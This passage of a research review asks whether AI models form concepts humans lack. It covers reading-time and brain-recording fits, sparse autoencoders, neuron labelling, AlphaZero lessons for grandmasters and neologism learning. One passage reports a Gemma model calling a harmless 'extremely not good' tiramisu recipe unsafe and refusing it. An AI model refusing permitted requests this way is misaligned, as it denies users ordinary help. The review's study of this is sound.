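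When the researchers compared each model's best layer, the trend with size reversed. On average across the datasets, larger models fitted the human data as well as smaller ones or better. Larger models still did worse in some cases, including a task in which readers chose between two possible next words.

The method may partly explain this reversal. *The Depth of a Prediction* points out that the researchers picked the best layer separately for each dataset and measured the fit on the same data they had used for fitting. Larger models also benefit from having more layers to choose from. However, in five sets of reading data, typically around 80 per cent of a large model's inner layers beat the best final-layer score in its family, so the result didn't depend on a few lucky layers.

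The early layers' predictions were also closer to those based on word pairs, which fits Michaelov and Levy's account. The early layers of a large model therefore seem to compute something like a reader's quick expectations, which the later layers improve on. These expectations remain inside the model, but its output no longer reflects them.

Slower human responses matched later layers better. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which shallower layers better capture ordinary reading and deeper layers better capture the reading of grammatically difficult sentences.

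### Brain recordings

One of these slower responses is the N400, a change in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is stronger when the word is unexpected. In *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, Michaelov and Bergen (2026) used Pythia models to predict N400 data from nine studies and reading times from four datasets. After the first 2 billion tokens of training, larger models and more training gave a worse fit to reading times but a better fit to the N400. They suggest that reading times depend more on surface statistics and the N400 more on meaning.

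Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, gives results closer to those for reading times. In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2025) tested 17 models on two sets of recordings, one from people listening to stories and one from people reading short passages. Surprisal from larger models fitted both sets worse. The trend was less regular than for reading times, and in one dataset it was no longer statistically significant when they averaged the recordings across participants. Lin and Schuler expect newer and larger models to fit much worse, but they tested none with more than 66 billion parameters.

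Studies that use a model's internal representations have often found the opposite. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) compared 23 models with fMRI recordings using representational similarity analysis and found that similarity rose with model size and the amount of training data.

The two approaches can disagree because surprisal is a single number for each word, while an internal representation contains hundreds or thousands. In many of these studies, a regression gives each of those numbers its own weight, so it can use the ones that resemble brain activity and ignore the rest. A high score from such a regression shows that human-like information exists somewhere in the model, whereas surprisal scores well only if the model's final prediction matches what people expect.

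Larger models also have longer lists of internal numbers, which makes any regression easier to fit. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) measured how much this matters in *Vectors from Larger Language Models*. Among 25 trained models, with lists of 768 to 9,216 numbers, the larger ones predicted human data better on three of five reading and fMRI datasets. But larger networks usually did better even among untrained Pythia models.

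Lin and colleagues then subtracted each untrained network's score from the score of its trained version. This difference, the benefit of training, shrank significantly with size in 14 of 20 comparisons, and on three of the five datasets it fell to zero at a few billion parameters. Trained models' raw scores still generally rose with size, but much of that rise came from larger models having more numbers to work with, so it is poor evidence that they process language more like people do.

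AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, avoided the problem by using the same number of units, 128, from every model. They chose the units that responded most selectively to sentences, which is also how neuroscientists locate the brain's language network. They did this for eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points in training.

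The models' match with brain recordings rose sharply early in training, peaked after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, and then levelled off or declined. Model size did not reliably predict the match. The match followed the models' progress in grammar more closely than their progress in world knowledge and reasoning, which continued long after the peak. It also stopped tracking how well the models predicted text, as they became better than people at guessing the next word.

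AlKhamissi and colleagues describe this as models outgrowing the human language network. That network is only part of the brain, so models could outgrow it without outgrowing people. A model that gets better at reasoning might come to resemble other brain regions, which the study's main comparisons left out.

The work also casts doubt on the evidence from representational similarity analysis. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that this method was worse than regression at distinguishing a model's response to real text from its response to random tokens. With regression and a fixed number of units, the match with the brain's language network stays roughly the same as models get larger.

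### From expectations to concepts

The reading-time results show that a model's predictions can diverge from human expectations as they become more accurate, but this doesn't establish that its concepts diverge too. A large model may differ from an ordinary reader only in having more information about familiar things, just as someone rereading a detective novel predicts the names and twists far better than a first-time reader but has the same concepts.

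In their 2024 study, Oh and colleagues attribute language models' accurate predictions of rare words to "superhumanly complex associations". Some of these associations could be machine-native concepts, but researchers can't identify them from surprisal, which is a single number for each word and doesn't show how the model made its prediction.

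## Can people name what is found inside models

To find out which concepts a model uses, researchers can split the network's internal activity into parts, describe each part in ordinary words and check whether the description fits. A part that nobody can describe might be a machine-native concept, or it might be a familiar concept that the method has split or labelled badly.

### Splitting activity into features

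Neurons, a network's individual units, are the obvious parts to describe, but many seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept, so each neuron helps represent several concepts.

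A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo this mixing. Researchers train it on the activity of one layer of the model. For each word, it turns the layer's list of numbers, x, into strengths for a much longer list of features, then tries to rebuild x from those features:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction, a list of numbers as long as x. Training adjusts wᵢ, bᵢ, dᵢ and c to make this total as small as possible:

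‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the features' strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, with values 3 and 4, every direction has a length of 1, and c is zero. Two features along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths 3 and 4, rebuild the pair perfectly with a penalty of 7λ. A single feature along (0.6, 0.8) with strength 5 also rebuilds it perfectly, but with a penalty of 5λ. If that combination occurs often, training tends to produce a single feature for it. Some autoencoders have no penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

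Ideally, replacing x with x̂ would not change how well a model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The estimate is two years old, and newer autoencoders may do less damage. But any part of x that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct has no feature to label. That part could contain machine-native concepts or only familiar ones that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, and the size of the error isn't enough to tell which.

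### How features get their labels

There are too many features for people to label by hand, so another language model usually labels them. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes the common procedure. The labelling model reads the passages on which a feature or neuron was most active and writes a short description, such as "legal clauses". A second model gets only the description and a passage, and predicts how active the feature will be at each word. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activity.

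The first large project of this kind used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000 of the labels (0.3 per cent) scored 0.8 or more. The other neurons may still stand for concepts familiar to people, because labelling models often write descriptions that are too broad, and the wording of the request can change the description. Feldhus and Kopf point out that even a high score may reflect the scoring model's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the label.

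A label can also describe when a neuron is active but miss what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that pushes the model towards writing "John", both in text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated label, which is based on when it is active, doesn't mention John. The neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible when judged by its inputs, but its effect on the output is easy to name.

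### Whether people understand vision features

The most careful test with human participants used vision models, not language models. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained sparse autoencoders on six vision models and analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that activated it strongly, heatmaps of where it was active, and an artificial image made to activate it as much as possible. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, while others described the feature in their own words.

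In the table, a pointing score of 50 means the person clicked on a spot of average activity, and 100 means they clicked on the peak. A separate vision-language model scored how well the descriptions fit the images, where 0.19 is chance. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Model | Trained on | Pointing | Fit | Agreement | Confidence (out of 5) |
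|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People understood the features of ViT-B better than those of the four newer models on all three measures. All five models are about the same size, so the difference must come from something other than size, most likely how developers trained them. The only size comparison is between ViT-S and ViT-B. ViT-B, the larger model, scored higher on pointing and agreement and about the same on fit.

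Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but their evidence is weak because they had only six models. For classifying images and dividing them into regions, performance correlated negatively with all three measures of understanding, with correlations from −0.48 to −0.77. None was statistically significant, but with so few models even a fairly strong relationship could easily miss significance. On a third task, grouping the parts of an object, the correlations were close to zero.

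The concentration of a feature's activity within the image was a better predictor of the pointing score, with a correlation of 0.91. Colin and colleagues suggest that the newer models may have developed "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people. However, a feature can be spread over a whole picture and still be familiar, such as "indoors" or "foggy". Colin and colleagues didn't test whether people could learn the features they had failed to understand.

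Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement.

### Chess concepts from layer to layer

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked inside a chess model for six concepts that chess players use, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The model has 270 million parameters and 18 layers, and plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. For each concept, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a layer's activity whether a position contains the concept.

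In layers 2 to 5, the probes were right 70 to 85 per cent of the time. By layer 15 their accuracy had fallen to 50 to 65 per cent, not much better than chance. Lomasov and colleagues see this as a drift towards alien representations as the model becomes more capable, but they tested one model of one size, and a change across its layers doesn't show what happens as models become more capable. The late layers have to turn an assessment of the position into a move, so a concept such as centre control may no longer be useful there. The probes test for only six human concepts, so they can show that these have faded but not what has replaced them.

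The researchers also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess in which the back-row pieces start in random places. They report that recognition fell by 10 to 20 per cent, but their detailed results show smaller drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across the six concepts and three kinds of probe, with an average of 7.6. They interpret the drop as a sign that the model had memorised patterns, and the model does play Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess. But the probes had also learned from ordinary positions, so some of the drop may have occurred because the probes themselves work less well on Chess960.

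### Human words tend to find human concepts

Like the comparisons with human judgements, the chess probes can find only concepts that people already have. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit at first, because they form features without using words. But the labels for those features then come from a model that learned its vocabulary from people.

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 passages and 900 of them are polite. The label "politeness" would seem correct, but the feature might track something people have no word for that overlaps with politeness in most ordinary text. The other 100 passages would contain the evidence for this, but a labeller who looks only at the strongest examples may never see them. The "sentiment neuron" that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim discuss raises the same worry, since a familiar name makes people less likely to look for cases where it fails.

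Looking for those cases is the best protection. Researchers can write a label from one set of passages and test it on another set for which rival labels lead to different predictions. They can also start from what the machine does and then look for a human description, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. Both approaches are harder than testing for a known concept. Feldhus and Kopf cite results in which features from sparse autoencoders did worse than probes. These results help explain why researchers often prefer to name the concept in advance.

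### The claim that neurons are already clean

In October 2026, the AI company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay in which the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata argues that most of this untangling is unnecessary. Cammarata had helped discover the examples that persuaded many researchers of superposition, and he now thinks that he and others misread them.

His clearest evidence comes from InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but when he retrained the network with newer design features and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. A small version might have one neuron for cars, while a large one had several for different kinds of car. If that is right, larger vision networks have more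 specific concepts, but people can still recognise them.

Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately and calls them poles. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs, while 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and standards have all changed since then, so the increase isn't evidence that models have become more human.

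Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He watched the neuron develop and sees one job that grew, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two. Counting this way risks confirmation bias, because an imaginative reader can find a link between almost any two things.

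A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In another test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from the description. This reversed 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

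However, telling passages that activate a neuron from random text is an easy test. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time about both active and inactive passages, it will flag about 50 wrong passages for every right one. The 73 per cent figure is more impressive, but it applies only where the neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons have unrelated functions.

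Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons, where she thinks it would cause too much interference. If she is right, neurons may be readable one by one, but the concepts in the residual stream would still have to be separated.

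The essay also met strong criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. The article also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the essay. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because people could know what most neurons respond to and still understand very little about how they work together.

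Neurons that are easy to explain on ordinary text may also be harder to explain on other data. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the difficulty depends on the dataset, and notes that one reason for studying models' internals was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Machine-native concepts might well matter most in those situations.

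A "clean" neuron isn't necessarily human-native either, because it could have one precise job for which people have no concept. Such neurons would presumably be among the 2 to 4 per cent that Cammarata doesn't yet understand, unless someone has given them a familiar but slightly wrong label and counted them in the 90 per cent. In a network with a million neurons, 3 per cent would be 30,000.

### Larger models use more neurons

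Tigges and colleagues tested only one model for how many neurons matter for each token (a word or word fragment). For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activity they were studying, and the model's average surprisal rose by just 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same 2.9 per cent limit to compare 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The table shows how many neurons the smallest and largest models in four families needed for each token.

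| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed still rose because the total grew 36-fold. If every neuron had an accurate five-word label, reading the labels of those needed for one token, at 250 words a minute, would take about 4.7 hours for the smallest Gemma and 95 hours for the largest. A larger model can therefore be harder to follow even if people can name everything in it.

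Part of the increase may come from the limit itself. Larger models start with lower surprisal, so a limit of 2.9 per cent allows them a smaller absolute rise. The count also doesn't show how many neurons are unfamiliar to people. inneratom-ai had not yet tested Cammarata's 90 per cent claim.

### The charge of reification

A more basic objection is that the features may not be real concepts at all. *Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026) accuses interpretability researchers of reification, which means treating an abstraction as a real thing. It compares the field to early IQ research. Psychologists such as Charles Spearman used factor analysis to reduce many correlated measurements to a few underlying numbers, then took one of those numbers to be intelligence itself. But factor analysis produces factors from any set of measurements, however unrelated, and people can usually think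 of a story to explain them.

Sparse autoencoders are open to the same objection. They return features from any numbers they are given, even the activity of untrained networks with random weights, and a language model will write a plausible label for each feature. The usual summary scores often fail to distinguish these features from those found in trained networks.

The comparison with IQ is weaker where researchers can intervene. Tigges and colleagues, like Shone and Dunlap, could switch off a neuron and see what changed, which Spearman couldn't do with his factor. If a model stops producing "John" when a neuron is off, the neuron contributes to that output. This doesn't show that the neuron's label is correct, since several descriptions may predict the same effect.

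Weatherby and colleagues also object that researchers from different laboratories disagree about what a model's internal representations are and how to find them. This disagreement affects measurements of the gap because the number of unnamed parts depends on how researchers divide the model. An autoencoder with ten times as many features may split one named feature into several unnamed ones, even if the model stays the same. To find out whether M−H grows with model size, researchers would have to divide small and large models in the same way and hold the labels to the same standard. None of these studies of language models has done this.

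## Experiments that teach machine concepts to people

The most direct test for machine-native concepts is to find one inside a machine and try to teach it to people. If they lacked the concept before the lesson and can use it afterwards, it was in M−H before the lesson. Chess suits this test because the best programs play far better than any person, and researchers can test what people have learned by giving them new positions to solve.

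### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses those suggestions to explore possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* looked for human chess concepts in the network and found many. Schut and colleagues instead looked for concepts that people lacked, so they started from AlphaZero's own choices.

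The researchers collected positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves, because ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training were more likely to matter there. In each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with others that its search had rejected. They assumed that a concept explained the choice and that a direction in the network's activity represented the concept.

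Let z⁺ₜ be a layer's activity after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ its activity after t moves of a rejected one. The researchers looked for a list of numbers, v, that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

and had the smallest possible L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of its entries:

‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

Keeping this sum small pushes most entries to zero, so v contains little besides the concept. In practice, the left side must also exceed the right by some margin, or a list of zeros would satisfy every condition. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

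Suppose a layer has only three numbers. Subtracting the rejected line's numbers from the preferred line's gives 2, 0 and 3 in one comparison, and 2, 1 and −1 in another. With a margin of 1, the solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0). The method selects the first number because it is the only one that is higher in the preferred line both times.

Schut and colleagues tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. On a collection of strategy puzzles, the vectors met their conditions in about 92 per cent of cases that hadn't been used to find the vectors. On concepts from the chess program Stockfish, the figure was about 76 per cent.

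### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Many of the vectors stood for known ideas or worked in only one position, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether another AI could learn the concept that a vector represented. The researchers chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained earlier versions on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these learned the concept more slowly. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors.

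The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, then counted the independent directions in its activity. In one late layer, the positions from AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 directions and those from human games produced 7,857. AlphaZero's positions were themselves no more varied than the human ones, spanning 728 directions compared with 730.

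The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in human games, and again from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

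Passing the novelty filter is only indirect evidence that people lack a concept. AlphaZero's network learned from its own games, so it may represent those games in more detail than human games, whatever people know. Players can also understand an idea that rarely comes up in recorded games. Testing strong players on the concepts provides better evidence.

### Lessons for four grandmasters

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all won world titles. Each player studied three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each test, and no two players had the same set. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations but no explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

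The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), reports the scores but does not identify which participant earned each one. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
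| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. One concept on which the score did not rise was giving up material for space. Before the lesson, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept. In the later test, the grandmaster considered the correct pawn advance but rejected it because Black's rook could then hold on to an extra pawn. AlphaZero evaluated the resulting rook placement as poor.

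### The Qc1 position

In one puzzle that illustrates such a concept, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king on f8, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. The grandmaster who analysed the position also chose that capture, and thought it was White's only way to equalise.

AlphaZero instead played Qc1, moving the queen back to White's first row. It had calculated that the attack on the king could not break through, and that White could keep an advantage only by regrouping on the other side of the board. The plan looks wrong to most players because it relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to prepare a defence.

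In AlphaZero's main line, White moves its rooks to e1 and c2 and its bishop to a4. White later sacrifices the bishop on c6, which draws the black queen there. White's knight then moves from c5 to b3, attacking a black rook and clearing the way for the rook on c2 to attack the queen.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it. Moving pieces from one side of the board to the other is a familiar idea, so the new part seems to be when to do it. Schut and colleagues include new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge in their definition of superhuman knowledge, so some of what they place in M−H consists of known ideas in unfamiliar circumstances.

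The study also found a concept that AlphaZero seems to lack. In one equal endgame, it chose a move that led straight to a draw. A grandmaster called this the worst choice in practice, because other moves carried no risk and gave the opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself, an equally strong opponent, so its training did not favor positions that a person would find hard to defend.

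### Limits of the chess study

The scores are good evidence that top players can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but they come from only four people. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The results were eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. That spread implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average is less precise than reported.

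The grandmaster study also had no control group. AlphaZero's solutions may have taught the players to look for surprising moves in general, rather than teaching them any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the comparison pupils did in the AI test.

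The scores may understate what the grandmasters learned. After the lesson, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as a wrong answer.

The study can't show how many machine concepts people are unable to learn. The researchers selected concepts that another AI could learn, so the eight gains out of 13 don't represent AlphaZero's concepts in general. The 97.6 per cent of vectors that failed the first filter can't be counted as alien concepts either, because a vector could fail if it worked in only one position. The method also finds only concepts that lie along a single direction in the network.

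For the same reasons, the study doesn't show whether the gap grows as a machine improves. Researchers could test that by extracting concepts from several versions of AlphaZero, from weak to strong, and measuring what share of each version's concepts the same players could learn.

### Go after AlphaGo

Studies of Go provide evidence from many more players. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) used a superhuman program to judge the quality of human moves played before and after AlphaGo appeared, and found that players had adapted to AI. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that human moves became better and more original.

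When the researchers left out every human move that matched the AI's best move, the remaining moves still improved sharply. This suggests that players learned something they could apply more widely, rather than just memorising the programs' moves. The result doesn't identify what they learned, and the researchers leave open whether the new ideas caused the improvement.

AlphaGo's move 37 is the usual example of a machine-native concept in Go, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim write that people have yet to understand the general concept behind it. Until someone states or teaches that concept, move 37 shows only that AlphaGo found a strong play that experts had not expected. It may have found the play through a general idea or through calculation specific to that position.

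### A controlled test of learning from machines

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) included the control group that the chess study lacked. Its 1,155 participants played a game in which they made ten moves through a network, winning or losing points with each move. Most people avoided losses and took the largest reward available, a strategy that could earn at most 2,000 points from ten rewards of 200. A better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 to reach rewards of 400, then collect seven of those for a total of 2,650.

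The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were AI programs that had practised on 1,000 networks. Each person in a later generation chose a player from the generation before, watched that player's moves and copied them before playing alone. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

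In the groups without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from there. In the groups with machines, people in the next generation always learned it. In nine of those 15 groups, people still used it in the last generation, long after the machines had gone. About 30 to 50 per cent of people in each of these later generations could also explain the strategy in writing.

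This is strong evidence that people can learn and pass on a strategy they would almost never find alone. But Brinkmann and colleagues designed the task to be hard to discover and easy to learn. In pilot experiments, people couldn't learn strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. Accepting a small loss for a larger gain is also an ordinary human idea, so people learned from the machines where to use a concept they already had.

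Outside games, some discoveries have been harder to turn into human skill. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes far better than people can. Scientists use its predictions, but it has not yet given them new intuitions about how proteins fold.

### Adding new words to a language model

A language model's concepts are harder to test because most questions have no single best answer. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed naming such concepts with new words, or neologisms, that both people and the model could use. In neologism learning, researchers train only the new word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

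The training examples end with a request such as "Give me a ~concept answer", where "~concept" is the new word. Each has a chosen reply, y⁺, that shows the concept and a rejected reply, y⁻, that doesn't. Let r(y) be the increase in the logarithm of a reply's probability since training began. Training adjusts the embedding to make this total as small as possible:

−log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]) − log σ(βr(y⁺))

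The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the total responds to changes in probability. The first term falls as the chosen reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The second term is needed because the first can fall even when both replies become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability drops further.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained three words for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The first, for length, replaced "ensure" in requests for replies of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. In their tests, no replies were the requested length without this word, but many were with it.

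They tested the second word, which was for diversity, by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten tries 69 per cent of the time. Without the word, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it about a 20 per cent chance of finding the number. The word made its guesses much more varied.

Length and diversity are human concepts that the researchers wanted Gemma to follow. The third word, "good", was meant to reveal Gemma's own standard. Gemma wrote seven replies to each of 50 requests and scored them from 1 to 5, and the word was trained on the difference between the best and worst. Gemma later gave "extremely good" replies an average score of 3.8, slightly above the 3.2 it gave "extremely not good" ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good", Gemma refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. It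 had often given its own refusals the lowest scores, so its idea of a bad answer included being unhelpful.

### Asking the model what a word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues later found that a model can often describe a word it has learned, an ability they call self-verbalisation. They asked a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model for synonyms and gave it 12 open questions, such as what answers of this kind are like. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarised the answers to the open questions into one definition.

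The definition might be invented, so the researchers checked it with plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the request with the definition or a synonym and measured whether the replies changed in the same way. In the table, 0 per cent means no change from Gemma's usual replies and 100 per cent means a match with the training examples. For short text, Gemma's usual replies averaged 787 words and the training examples 90, so a score of 105 per cent means about 55 words.

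| Concept | New word | Definition | Most common synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The definitions worked well on average, but a high score doesn't prove that a definition is accurate. Gemma described wrong answers as "a digital shrug", and the summary included an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters. Such replies would score highly for wrongness, but a reader wouldn't learn from that definition to recognise plausible but false answers.

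Some of the synonyms surprised the researchers, such as "lack" for single-sentence answers. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that "lack" reproduced the new word's terse tone better than a plain request for a single sentence. In another case, asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering.

Part of this strangeness may come from the method, because each new word's embedding starts as a copy of an existing word's. The word for short text started as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for flattery started as "single", and its synonyms included "unique". These synonyms look like traces of the starting words. They still affected the replies, since "identical" closed 57 per cent of the gap for short text. But an odd synonym is weak evidence that the model has an unfamiliar concept.

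In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained a new word for child-friendly answers. When they asked the model to describe the word, it sometimes invented other words, such as "Poornessily". They suspect these were failed attempts to produce the new word, caused by too few examples of it in the replies used for training.

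### Whether people need new words

One objection is that existing words are enough, since people often extend their knowledge by combining them, and a long enough description might explain any machine concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim agree that such a description may exist but argue that it could be too cumbersome to use, as in their example of the house.

The results so far mostly support the objection. In tests by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, ordinary English definitions did nearly as well as the new words. Park and colleagues compared their learned words with the English instructions they had used to write the training examples. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5 per cent of the gap and the instructions closed 94.8 per cent. For child-friendly answers, the instructions did better, closing 85.7 per cent compared with 69.2 per cent for the new word.

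However, the results of these tests were almost guaranteed. The researchers had produced the training examples by describing the concepts in English, so an English description already existed. A fair test would start with a concept that nobody knows how to describe.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues came closest with a word for replies to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability than to a reference reply. Replies met this criterion 67 per cent of the time with the learned word, compared with 28 per cent with five examples in the prompt. They trained this word together with words for short replies and for replies with more numbers, and it also helped when they asked for all three properties at once. But they compared the word with examples, so we don't know whether a good description would have worked as well.

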